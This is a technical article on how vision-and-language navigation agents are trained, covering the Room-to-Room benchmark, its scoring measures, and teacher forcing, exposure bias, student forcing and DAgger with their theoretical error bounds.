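# Teacher forcing, student forcing and reinforcement fine-tuning in instruction-following navigation

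## The navigation task and the choices made in training

Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is an artificial intelligence task in which an agent follows a written instruction to move through a building that it sees only through images. The agent is a program, nearly always a neural network, and the building is usually a simulation made from photographs of a real one. The three main ways to train the agent are to have it copy recorded correct actions, to correct it along paths it chose itself, and to reward it based on how well it does. All three can produce an agent that stops where the instruction ends, but the usual scores often don't show whether it followed the instruction along the way or merely reached the right place.

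### Room-to-Room

Most of the research builds on Room-to-Room (R2R), a benchmark that Anderson, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017). It uses 10,800 panoramic photographs taken about 2.25 m apart in 90 houses, apartments, hotels, offices and churches. The simulator treats each building as a graph whose nodes, called viewpoints, are the places where a camera stood. An edge joins two viewpoints if they are no more than 5 m apart and a robot could go straight from one to the other. A building has 117 viewpoints on average, and a viewpoint has about four neighbours. The agent jumps from one viewpoint to a neighbouring one without passing through the space between them.

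To make the routes, Anderson and colleagues picked a start and a goal, usually in different rooms, and took the shortest path between them. They kept only paths that were at least 5 m long and had four to six edges, which left 7,189 routes with an average length of 10 m. Paid online workers viewed the routes in 3D and wrote three sets of directions for each, giving 21,567 instructions with an average length of 29 words. An instruction's reference route is the route it was written to describe.

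The instructions vary a lot. For one route through an office building, one worker mentioned the hallway and the number on the door at the end, while another only told the robot to turn left out of the room and enter the first room on the left. Anderson and colleagues asked for directions that would let "a smart robot" find the goal, and told the workers that the robot didn't have to follow the path on the screen exactly. The instructions therefore describe partly a route and partly a destination.

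The agent begins each episode at the starting position and receives the instruction and one image. The episode ends when the agent chooses a stop action.

### Low-level and panoramic actions

The first Room-to-Room agents had six low-level actions: turn left, turn right, look up, look down, go forward and stop. Each turn is 30 degrees, and going forward takes the agent to the reachable viewpoint nearest the centre of its view. An agent with its back to the correct door has to turn six times before it can go through.

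*Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018) replaced this with a panoramic action space. At each viewpoint, the agent receives 36 views covering its whole surroundings (12 headings at 3 elevations). It then either stops or picks one of the directions in which it can move, and the software does the turning. This change alone raised the success rate in buildings new to the agent from 19.9% to 31.2%.

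The effect also appears in much larger models. In *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models*, Kåsene and Lison (2025) trained the same three-billion-parameter model with each type of action and got 26% success on the test set with low-level actions and 41% with panoramic ones. A route takes about 13 low-level decisions but only 6 panoramic ones, which probably explains much of the gap. When Kåsene and Lison kept the models on the reference route and checked each decision, both were right 73% of the time. If mistakes were independent, that accuracy would give a flawless run of 6 decisions about 15% of the time and of 13 decisions less than 2% of the time. The measured rates in unseen buildings were 15% and 3%.

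A panorama also shows the agent more, and Kåsene and Lison could not tell how much of the gain came from that. The agent's view and its set of possible actions are separate design decisions. For instance, *PanoVLN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model panoramas but has it predict sequences of turns and movements.

Panoramic actions assume that the places the agent can go are already known. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) objected that the graph gives the agent a map of passable connections, flawless movement across several metres, and exact knowledge of its position, none of which a real robot has automatically. They moved the routes into a continuous version of the same buildings, known as VLN-CE or R2R-CE, where the agent moves forward 0.25 m or turns 15 degrees at a time. An average route takes about 56 actions.

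### Scores, and seen and unseen buildings

Navigation error is the shortest-path distance through the graph from where the agent stops to the goal. An episode is a success if this error is under 3 m. An agent can therefore stop about one viewpoint away from the goal and still succeed, but it cannot succeed by standing still, since every route is at least 5 m long. The success rate (SR) is the share of successful episodes. Oracle success also counts episodes in which the agent came within 3 m of the goal at any point but then walked on. A large gap between the two rates means that the agent has trouble stopping at the right point.

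Why insist on stopping at all? A working group on navigation research, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, gave the reason: an agent that gets credit for passing near the goal may only have stumbled on it. The group also proposed what became the standard summary score, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \operatorname{mean}_i\left[S_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)\right]$$

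The mean runs over all episodes. $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if not, $\ell_i$ is the shortest distance from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the distance the agent covered. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, as does one that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists known weaknesses of SPL. Turning on the spot does not lower the score. Long routes also leave more room for detours than short ones, so SPL figures from datasets with different route lengths are not comparable.

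All four measures use the goal but not the rest of the reference route. Room-to-Room's scoring deliberately leaves out the path because many instructions do not specify one. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) still writes the field's overall objective as maximising the probability of ending near the target. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that, under goal-only scoring, an agent can ignore the instruction, head straight for the goal and get a perfect SPL. It proposed CLS, which scores how closely a path follows the reference route. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Magalhaes and Jain, 2019) added nDTW, which also accounts for the order of points along the route.

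Researchers report scores separately for seen buildings, which the agent trained in, and unseen ones. Room-to-Room's training set has 14,025 instructions in 61 buildings. The seen validation set has 1,020 instructions for new routes in those same buildings. The unseen validation set has 2,349 instructions in 11 other buildings, and the test set has 4,173 in a further 18. The goals of the test routes are secret, so researchers submit their agents' paths to a server for scoring.

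Anderson and colleagues' best agent succeeded in 38.6% of episodes in buildings seen during training and 21.8% in unseen ones. An agent that picked a random direction and took five steps forward succeeded in 16.3% of the unseen episodes. Longer training kept raising the success rate in seen buildings but not in unseen ones. Anderson and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned to associate words with how particular buildings looked. People given the same task on the test set succeeded 86.4% of the time.

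That gap has mostly closed. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports 81% in seen buildings, 77% in unseen ones and 74% on the test set. Agents passed people on SPL in 2024, when Wang, Li and colleagues reported 78% on the test set, against 76% for humans, in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*. Their agent was trained on some 20 million machine-written instructions.

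The continuous version is harder. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports that a two-billion-parameter model succeeds in 53.3% of the 1,839 unseen episodes. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) reports 26 successes in 50 episodes for a system built around a general-purpose OpenAI model with no navigation training, though 50 episodes are too few for a close comparison. Physical robots do worse still. In tests accompanying the survey by Wang and colleagues, one camera-only method fell from 61% success in simulation to 22% in real rooms.

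### Three choices in training

Training adjusts the policy, the function that gives a probability to each possible next action. It is written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, I)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the instruction $I$ and all the images $o_{\le t}$ so far, where $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable weights. The expert is the program that supplies the correct next action during training. In Room-to-Room, the expert is a shortest-path planner. Unlike the agent, which has only its view and its memory, the planner has access to the whole graph, so it can compute the next action towards the goal from any viewpoint in the building.

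When the training signal is a correct action $a_t^*$, the usual quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid o_{\le t}, I)$$

A step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gave the correct action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most. The formula does not specify how the agent reaches the places where the expert labels the correct action.

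The first of three choices in training is whether the expert or the agent's own policy determines which places the agent visits. If the expert does, it moves the agent along the reference route regardless of what the agent would have done.

Another choice is what signal to give the agent at each place. The signal can be based on the goal, such as the next step on the shortest path to it, or on the route described in the instructions, such as the way back to that route after a wrong turn.

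The remaining choice is whether the training signal is a correct action or a reward. This choice is independent of whether the signal is based on the goal or the route, since a correct action can point to either and a reward can measure closeness to either. With rewards $r_t$, training maximises the expected total reward $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$ over the paths that the policy itself produces.

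| Method | Who decides where the agent goes | What the agent is told there | Form of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | The expert, along the reference route | The next action on that route | Correct action |
| Student forcing | The agent, by sampling from its own policy | Usually the next action on the shortest path to the goal | Correct action |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent, by sampling from its own policy | How well it did, by whatever measure the designer picks | Reward |

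Teacher forcing takes the fewest resources of the three methods. It needs only recordings, and Kåsene and Lison trained their models without running a simulator. But the agent gets no practice in the places its own mistakes will take it, a mismatch between training and use known as exposure bias. The other two methods require the agent to move around during training, because what it sees next depends on what it just did.

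A reward also carries less information than a correct action. A panoramic agent has about five actions to choose from: moving to one of roughly four neighbours, or stopping. The expert's label identifies the correct action, while a reward only scores the one the agent took. The reward also often comes only at the end of the episode, when it is hard to tell which actions deserve credit. Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022) name this as a central difficulty in their survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation*. However, a reward doesn't require an expert that knows the right action. It can be based on anything a program can compute from the path, including how well the path fits the instruction.

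### A ring of five viewpoints

A small made-up building shows the difference between following the instruction and reaching the goal. Its five viewpoints, A, B, C, D and E, lie in a ring, with 4 m between neighbours. The agent starts at A and the goal is E. The instruction describes the long way round, A-B-C-D-E, which is 16 m. But A and E are also neighbours, so the shortest path is a single 4 m hop.

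Suppose one agent follows the instruction and another ignores it, moving directly from A to E. Both stop at the goal with a navigation error of zero, so both succeed. The first agent's SPL is 4/16, or 0.25, which is lower than the SPL of 1 for the agent that ignored the instruction. A third agent that moves directly to E but then continues to D and stops has an error of 4 m, so it fails, though it counts as an oracle success.

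The distances also affect what an expert would teach. From C or D, the shortest path to E continues along the described route, but from B it goes back through A, which is 8 m compared with 12 m through C. A planner given only the goal would therefore turn the agent round after its first correct step.

Room-to-Room contains no such route, because each of its routes is the shortest path between start and goal. For A and E, that path is the 4 m hop, which would have been excluded as too short. On a real Room-to-Room route, an agent that follows the instruction exactly and an agent that knows the shortest way to the goal normally walk the same path and get the same scores. Routes that double back or go the long way round came in 2019, when Jain and colleagues joined Room-to-Room routes end to end.

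## Teacher forcing and exposure bias

Teacher forcing minimises the cross-entropy loss with every state taken from the reference route:

$$L_{\mathrm{TF}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid s_t^*, I)$$

Here $s_t^*$ is the agent's state at step $t$ when all its earlier actions were correct. The state includes the current image and whatever the network retains of earlier images and actions. If the policy favours a wrong action at step 3 during training, the loss goes up, but the program still carries out the correct action, so step 4 begins in the right place. After training, the agent carries out the action it rates most likely and has to continue from the resulting state, even if the action was wrong.

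In the ring of five viewpoints, the instruction describes the long way round from A to E. Teacher forcing turns this into five training examples: go from A to B, from B to C, from C to D, from D to E, and stop. All five follow the described route, so nothing in the training signal favours the shortcut from A to E. Suppose the trained agent takes that shortcut by mistake. During training it reached E only from D, after four moves. Now it arrives from A after one move, with a different view and history. It might stop, carry on to D, or go back, but training never computed a loss for any of these choices in that state.

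### Where the two terms come from

The term "teacher forcing" comes from research on recurrent neural networks, which take some of their earlier output as input at the next step. During training, teacher forcing replaces that output with the correct one. Later work usually credits the term to Williams and Zipser (1989), whose *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* derived a way to train such networks while they run. The term was in wider use at about that time, since *The 'Moving Targets' Training Algorithm* refers readers to a comparison between its method and teacher forcing.

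Roboticists developed teacher forcing independently and call it behaviour cloning. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri et al., 2022) shows that the two are equivalent. Behaviour cloning minimises the average loss over the states that the expert visits, and if that loss is the negative log probability of the expert's action, it is the teacher-forcing loss. Researchers can therefore apply results about imitation in robotics to language models, and vice versa.

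In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) gave the name "exposure bias" to the problem that a language model trained this way receives only correct text during training but has to continue its own text in use. They also criticised training for scoring one word at a time when evaluation scores the whole text, which is a separate problem from exposure bias. Navigation has both problems, the second because the loss scores single actions while the success rate scores whole episodes.

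Exposure bias comes from the training procedure, so a different procedure can reduce it. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) contrasts it with label bias, a distortion that may be harder to remove and that comes from the structure of models that compute a separate set of probabilities at every step.

### A wrong word and a wrong turn

When a translation program picks a wrong word, only the text written so far changes. The program can still use the full source sentence to choose the next word. When a navigation agent takes a wrong turn, its history changes too, but so does everything it sees next, including which actions are available. The agent still has the instruction, but if the next sentence is about walking past a piano, it offers little help to an agent in a bathroom.

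Mistakes are easier to undo in navigation than in text generation. Every edge of the Room-to-Room graph works in both directions, so an agent can always go back, while a language model normally can't delete a word. But teacher forcing gives the agent no practice at going back. Every Room-to-Room route is a shortest path, which never passes through the same viewpoint twice, so none of the 14,025 training instructions comes with an example of backtracking.

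### The compounding-error bound

How much can this cost? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived an upper limit that grows with the square of the number of steps. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states on the expert's own paths. If $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, then, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

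$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

If the agent and the expert start in the same place, the agent visits the same states and incurs the same costs as long as it makes the expert's choices. The probability that it first disagrees at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, its error rate on the expert's states at that step, so the probability that it ever disagrees is at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t = T\varepsilon$. After a disagreement, the extra cost is at most 1 on each remaining step, and at most $T$ steps remain. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T \cdot T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$.

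The argument assumes nothing about what the agent does after its first mistake, so it has to cover the worst case, which can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Their formula for this example gives about 11 expected mistakes over 56 steps at an error rate of 1%. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be 0.56.

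Two of the bound's assumptions matter a lot in navigation. First, the error rate $\varepsilon$ has to hold for the states the expert would visit in the episodes being judged, so an error rate measured on the training routes is little evidence of the error rate in a new building. Second, the quadratic growth depends on a loss at every step. The success rate counts one outcome per episode, so a failed episode loses 1 in total, however many steps it had. With a maximum loss of 1 instead of $T$, the same argument limits the drop in success rate to $T\varepsilon$, which grows only linearly with the length of the route, even though the number of wrong actions can grow quadratically.

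### An agent that never recovers

Suppose an agent has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each action until its first mistake, after which all its actions are wrong. The probability of completing $T$ actions without a mistake is then $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The table compares a route of 6 panoramic moves with one of 56 low-level actions, the average in the continuous version of the task.

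| Error per step | Steps | Probability of a flawless run | Expected wrong actions, no recovery | Expected wrong actions, no carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 56 | 0.06 | 38 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 56 | 0.57 | 13 | 0.56 |

An error rate that is tolerable over 6 moves makes almost every run of 56 actions fail. To match the panoramic agent's 0.74, the low-level agent would need an error rate of about 0.55% per action. Many low-level actions only repeat the previous one, such as moving another 0.25 m forward along a corridor, which makes such a low rate more plausible.

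Real agents can do much better than this, partly because success doesn't require a flawless run. Kåsene and Lison's models reached the goal far more often than they reproduced the reference route exactly, so in most successful episodes the agent probably departed from the route at least once. Some agents will have returned to it, some will have found another way, and some will have stopped at a neighbouring viewpoint less than 3 m from the goal, all of which count equally towards the success rate.

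Mistakes also aren't independent. If an agent never errs on the easy half of the instructions and errs 10% of the time on the rest, its average error rate is still 5%. But its chance of completing 56 steps without a mistake is 0.50, compared with 0.06 if mistakes were independent. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, adds that $T$ is best understood as the length of time over which one mistake can do damage. If an agent normally gets back on track within three steps, a mistake early in a long route does no more damage than one near the end.

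Agents can also do worse than an estimate with a fixed $\varepsilon$, because their error rate tends to rise after a mistake. Bagnell describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game by copying a person. A small steering error took the car away from the middle of the road, where nearly all the training images came from. The program then steered less accurately and often left the road. In navigation, an agent that is right 95% of the time on the reference route could do little better than guessing in a room off that route.

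### What later theory revised

The quadratic bound was long the main theoretical argument against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the bound is too pessimistic for the loss people use in practice. Ross and Bagnell's analysis multiplies the average error per step by the number of steps, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the probability of any disagreement along the whole path.

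The logarithm makes this possible. Adding up the log-probabilities of the actions in a demonstration gives the log-probability of the entire sequence of actions, so minimising the loss fits the policy to whole paths. The second part of the proof is that the agent and the expert have identical paths until they first disagree. The probability of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the agent is choosing the moves, and going from training to use adds no extra factor of $T$. With $n$ demonstrations, an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, and a finite set $\Pi$ of policies to choose from, the shortfall satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

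$$\text{expert's expected reward} - \text{agent's expected reward} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$R$ is the largest total reward an episode can give, and $T$ does not appear in the bound. If only success counts, $R$ is 1 and the bound does not grow with route length. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. This doesn't contradict the table, which assumes that every extra step adds a new, independent chance of a mistake. Foster and colleagues limit the probability of any mistake on the whole path, and under their conditions that limit depends on the number of demonstrations and the size of the policy set, but not on the length of the route.

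Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly support this. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with episode length in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but it did in a task where a model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute the growth to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer strings.

Quadratic growth returns when rewards come at every step and either the policy has separate weights for each time step or the expert's actions vary at random. The result also requires realizability, which means that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert exactly. Without it, the older bound can still be tight. When the result's conditions hold, no method that queries the expert interactively can improve on plain imitation for every set of policies, which weakens the usual theoretical case for DAgger.

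Navigation agents meet some of these conditions. They use the same weights at every step, and a shortest-path planner normally gives one answer per viewpoint. Realizability is much more doubtful, because the planner has the whole map and the agent doesn't. If the instruction says to take the door on the left and there are two such doors, the planner uses the map to pick the correct one, and no setting of the agent's weights can reproduce that. Bagnell wrote in 2015 that assuming realizability is generally far too strict. The 2024 result therefore shows that long routes need not be quadratically harder to learn by imitation, but it gives no guarantee for a navigation agent.

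### Exposure bias and new buildings

Agents also fail in unseen buildings because a door or staircase may look unlike anything in the training images. The agent can then choose wrongly even when all its earlier actions were correct, whereas exposure bias only affects it after it has made a mistake.

Keeping the agent on the reference route separates exposure bias from other causes of error, because every history is then correct. Kåsene and Lison's models were still wrong 27% of the time under these conditions, and exposure bias explains none of those errors. Exposure bias affects how often an agent that has gone wrong still reaches the goal, but not the probability of a flawless run, because a flawless run never leaves the states that teacher forcing covers.

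For the same reason, the performance gap between seen and unseen buildings doesn't measure exposure bias. Anderson and colleagues' student-forced agent chose its own moves throughout training, but its success rate was still far lower in unseen buildings. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) similarly criticised an earlier attempt to measure exposure bias by comparing a language model's performance on training and test data, because that comparison mostly measures generalisation.

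Exposure bias can also be mistaken for a failure to generalise. Bagnell's steering program went off the road three or four times a lap, and more data of the same kind didn't fix this. Yet it made about as many errors on held-out images as on its training images, so the problem was exposure bias, with hardly any failure to generalise.

### How much exposure bias matters

Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does in practice, and most of the evidence comes from text generation. He et al. tested this directly by giving a language model trained on Wikipedia articles the start of a passage, taken either from a real article or from the model's own output, and having it write the next 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should do much better after real text. On standard automatic scores, the advantage was about 1% or less, and it did not grow as the opening increased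 from 20 words to 60. Human raters found a similar difference in quality, and a difference of about 3% in how well the continuation fit the opening.

The model also recovered from a corrupted opening. Shuffling the opening's words lowered its score by 6 to 10%, but the effect faded as the model kept writing. He and colleagues concluded that a model's own text is close enough to real text to stay within its "comfort zone", and that self-recovery stops errors from building up. They acknowledged that their tests are only a proxy, since a model that ignored all previous words would pass them easily but write nonsense.

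Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, continue 20,000 article openings to a length of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step they measured how far its predictions were from those of a reference version of GPT-2 that had extra training on the same kind of articles. The total error grew almost quadratically with length. When the model always picked its most likely next token, the total was 61% higher than it would have been if errors had not accumulated. It was 39% higher when the model sampled at random from its predictions.

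The disagreement comes partly from the set-ups. He and colleagues mostly used random sampling and short passages, which both make error accumulation harder to see. Arora and colleagues' measure relies on a reference model that was also trained by teacher forcing, so its predictions are least reliable on the kind of broken text where the measured error is largest. Still, their figures are evidence that self-recovery has limits over several hundred steps.

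A third result suggests that the problem is larger on unfamiliar material. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on medical texts and tested them on other subjects, such as law and film subtitles. Hallucinations, meaning fluent English unrelated to the source, made up 1 to 2% of translations of medical texts and 33 to 35% of translations on the other subjects. Further training with a method that scores the system's own complete translations made almost no difference on medical texts, but it reduced hallucinations on the other subjects from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another.

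Their explanation is that the original system relied too heavily on the words it had already generated. On unfamiliar subjects, after the first few words, it gave random English sentences about the same probability as the correct translation, so an early mistake didn't make the words that followed less probable. The gain doesn't measure exposure bias alone, because the additional training also changed the objective from single words to whole sentences.

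Navigation is closer to translation than to open-ended writing, because an agent in the wrong room has to find its way back, while a language model that drifts away from its opening can still produce a good paragraph about something else. The counterpart of a hallucinated translation is a sensible route through the building that is unrelated to the instruction. By this analogy, exposure bias should do more harm in unseen buildings than in seen ones. In the first navigation results, however, from Anderson and colleagues' experiment, student forcing's advantage over teacher forcing was larger in seen buildings (11.5 percentage points) than in unseen ones (2.2).

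## Student forcing, scheduled sampling and DAgger

Student forcing tackles exposure bias by letting the agent choose its own moves during training, while the expert supplies the correct action at every place the agent reaches. In Anderson and colleagues' version, training on one instruction works like this:

1. The agent starts at the beginning of the route with the instruction and its first view.
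2. The policy gives a probability to each possible action.
3. The planner finds the next action on the shortest path to the goal from the agent's current position and heading.
4. The program adds the negative log probability of the planner's action to the loss.
5. The program draws an action at random from the policy's probabilities, and the agent carries it out, whether or not it matches the planner's.
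6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the agent stops or runs out of time. The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss.

As a formula:

$$L_{\mathrm{SF}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a^*(s_t) \mid s_t, I), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, I)$$

$a^*(s_t)$ is the planner's action in the state $s_t$ that the agent has reached, and the sampled action $a_t$ determines the next state. Teacher forcing differs only in step 5, where the agent takes the planner's action instead of $a_t$.

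In the same ring of five viewpoints, a shorter instruction describes the route from A through B to C. At A, the planner's action is to go to B. If the policy gives B a probability of 0.6, the loss increases by 0.51. If the program then draws E, the planner's next action is to go to D, because the shortest way from E to C is 8 m through D, compared with 12 m back through A and B. If the policy gives D a probability of 0.2, the loss increases by another 1.61.

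Student forcing is still imitation learning and uses no reward. The sampled action decides where the agent goes next, but its probability doesn't appear in the loss unless it is also the planner's action. If the agent takes a door the planner wouldn't have chosen and still reaches the goal, reinforcement learning with a reward for success would make that door more likely next time, whereas student forcing would make it less likely.

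Training with student forcing still doesn't match use exactly. Anderson and colleagues' agent sampled actions from its predicted probabilities during training but always took the most likely action in evaluation, so its training paths wandered more. The loss also treats the places visited as fixed. Changing the weights affects both the agent's predictions at those places and which places it reaches, but student forcing accounts only for the first effect when it adjusts the weights.

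### DAgger

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses the same idea but collects its data in rounds:

1. In the first round, the expert moves the agent. The program records the expert's action in every state and trains a policy on these pairs, which amounts to teacher forcing.
2. In each later round $i$, the program collects new paths. At each step, the expert chooses the move with probability $\beta_i$, and the current policy chooses it otherwise.
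3. Whoever chose the move, the program records the expert's action in every state along the path and adds these pairs to the dataset.
4. The program trains a new policy on the whole dataset, including all earlier rounds.
5. After the last round, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

The simplest schedule sets $\beta_i$ to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, and Ross and colleagues found that this often works best. Letting the expert make some of the moves in later rounds can help when early policies are so bad that they mostly visit useless states. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the early policies left Mario stuck against the same obstacle, which filled the dataset with near-identical examples. Halving the expert's share of the moves each round freed him often enough to collect more varied data, and the final policy got slightly further.

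Krantz and colleagues brought DAgger to continuous navigation. In their $n$th round, the expert chose each action with probability $0.75^n$. They collected 5,000 paths per round, then trained for four passes over everything collected so far, and stopped after 6 to 10 rounds. *SASRA* (Irshad, Mithun and colleagues, 2021) describes reducing the expert's probability in the same way. Even at $n = 10$, when the expert chooses each action with a probability of only 5.6%, the chance that it never intervenes over 56 actions is about 4%. Many of its interventions will change nothing, though, because the policy would have chosen the same action.

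More recent work with large models has used fewer rounds. In *Efficient-VLN*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an initial model on 30,000 recorded paths, used it to collect 30,000 more, and then trained the final model on both sets plus 46,000 paths from another dataset. During collection, the model chooses the action at step $t$ with probability $0.6^{t/T}$, where $T$ is the length of the reference path. The expert chooses otherwise, so its share grows from 0 at the start to 0.4 at $t = T$. They argue that early mistakes matter most, because they affect everything that follows, and that the expert's growing share keeps a lost agent from wandering indefinitely.

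### What DAgger guarantees

The compounding-error bound for teacher forcing uses the error rate on the expert's states. DAgger's guarantee uses $\varepsilon$, the policy's average error rate on the states it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

To see why, imagine that the agent acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the episode. The expected cost is the expert's when $t = 0$ and the agent's when $t = T$. Each additional step given to the agent raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the agent makes a mistake at that step. Over $T$ steps, this adds up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

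In the continuous task, a wrong 15-degree turn wastes two actions, the turn itself and the turn back. If every mistake wasted only two actions, an error rate of 1% over 56 steps would waste at most about 1.1 actions. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ for teacher forcing allows about 31.

The harder part is to find a policy with a low error rate on its own states, because those states change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues treat this as a problem in online learning, where a learner puts forward a policy $\pi_i$ in each round and then receives a loss $\ell_i(\pi_i)$. Here the loss is the policy's average error on the states it visited in that round. A learner is "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

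$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) - \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi) \le \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

If the best policy's average loss is $\varepsilon_N$, the $N$ policies have an average loss of at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, each measured on the states it visits. At least one of them does as well as the average, so DAgger has produced a policy with a low error rate on its own states. With enough rounds (roughly $uT$, ignoring logarithmic factors), the extra cost of that policy is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

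The guarantee has several conditions:

- **The expert can label any state the agent reaches.** A planner with the full map can do this instantly. A person would have to watch the agent and keep saying what they would have done.
- **Mistakes are cheap to fix.** If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ grows with $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Wrong moves are easy to undo in Room-to-Room, but stopping too early ends the episode.
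- **The expert's share of the moves fades out.** The average of $\beta_i$ over all rounds has to approach zero, or the policy will have trained on paths that it can't produce alone.
- **Some available policy does well on all the states visited.** Otherwise $\varepsilon_N$ is large. These states include rooms that the instruction never mentions.
- **The loss is strongly convex**, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Training on all the data so far is then a no-regret method. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so for them the guarantee is a motivation and not a proof.

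If only the success rate counts, $u$ is at most 1 and DAgger's bound is $T\varepsilon$, which has the same form as teacher forcing's bound. The two still differ because DAgger's $\varepsilon$ applies to the places the agent itself will visit.

Foster and colleagues' analysis of plain imitation weakened the case for DAgger further, but it measured labelling in whole paths. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) measured it in individual states. Its method runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one random state from the resulting path, and updates the policy before running it again. With $N$ labels, the shortfall is at most about $uT\log|\Pi|/N$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The comparable bound for plain imitation replaces $u$ with $R$, the largest total reward in an episode. Asking the expert therefore has the better guarantee when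 one mistake loses much less reward than $R$, unless labels on the agent's own states are far more expensive than recorded ones. On several simulated walking and running tasks, the method matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labels.

Neither way of counting fits navigation very well, because a planner can produce labels with almost no computation. The main limits are human-written instructions and simulator time. Student forcing and DAgger can both get new labels for an old instruction by sending the agent somewhere new. Li and Zhang also assume that some available policy reproduces the expert exactly, which is as doubtful here as it was for Foster and colleagues' result.

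### Is student forcing a form of DAgger?

Anderson and colleagues wrote that student forcing is "equivalent to an online version of DAGGER". In both methods, the agent visits places that its own policy leads it to, the expert labels them, and the policy learns to predict the labels. The differences are in how training uses these labels:

| | DAgger | Student forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves the agent | The expert at first, then the policy with a shrinking share for the expert | The policy, from the first step ($\beta = 0$) |
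| Data used in an update | Paths from all rounds so far | The latest batch of paths |
| Training between collections | Training on the whole dataset | One small adjustment of the weights |
| Policy kept at the end | The best one on validation data | The one after a fixed number of updates |

The word "online" is well justified because Ross and colleagues' proof works for any no-regret learner, and storing all the data is only one way to get such a learner. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explicitly includes gradient descent on each newly collected dataset, which is essentially what student forcing does. Setting $\beta$ to zero from the start also satisfies the condition that the expert's share fades out.

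"Equivalent" is too strong, however. The proof for gradient descent also needs a convex loss. Without one, a network can forget what it learned from earlier paths, and student forcing never trains it on those paths again. Krantz and colleagues draw the same contrast between DAgger and scheduled sampling, since DAgger's policy after round $n$ is trained on the paths from every round up to $n$. The guarantee also covers only the best policy in the sequence or one picked at random, which may not be the last policy.

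DAgger can train on each stored path many times, while student forcing needs new paths for every update. This difference matters more for models with billions of parameters, which take much longer to choose each action.

### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

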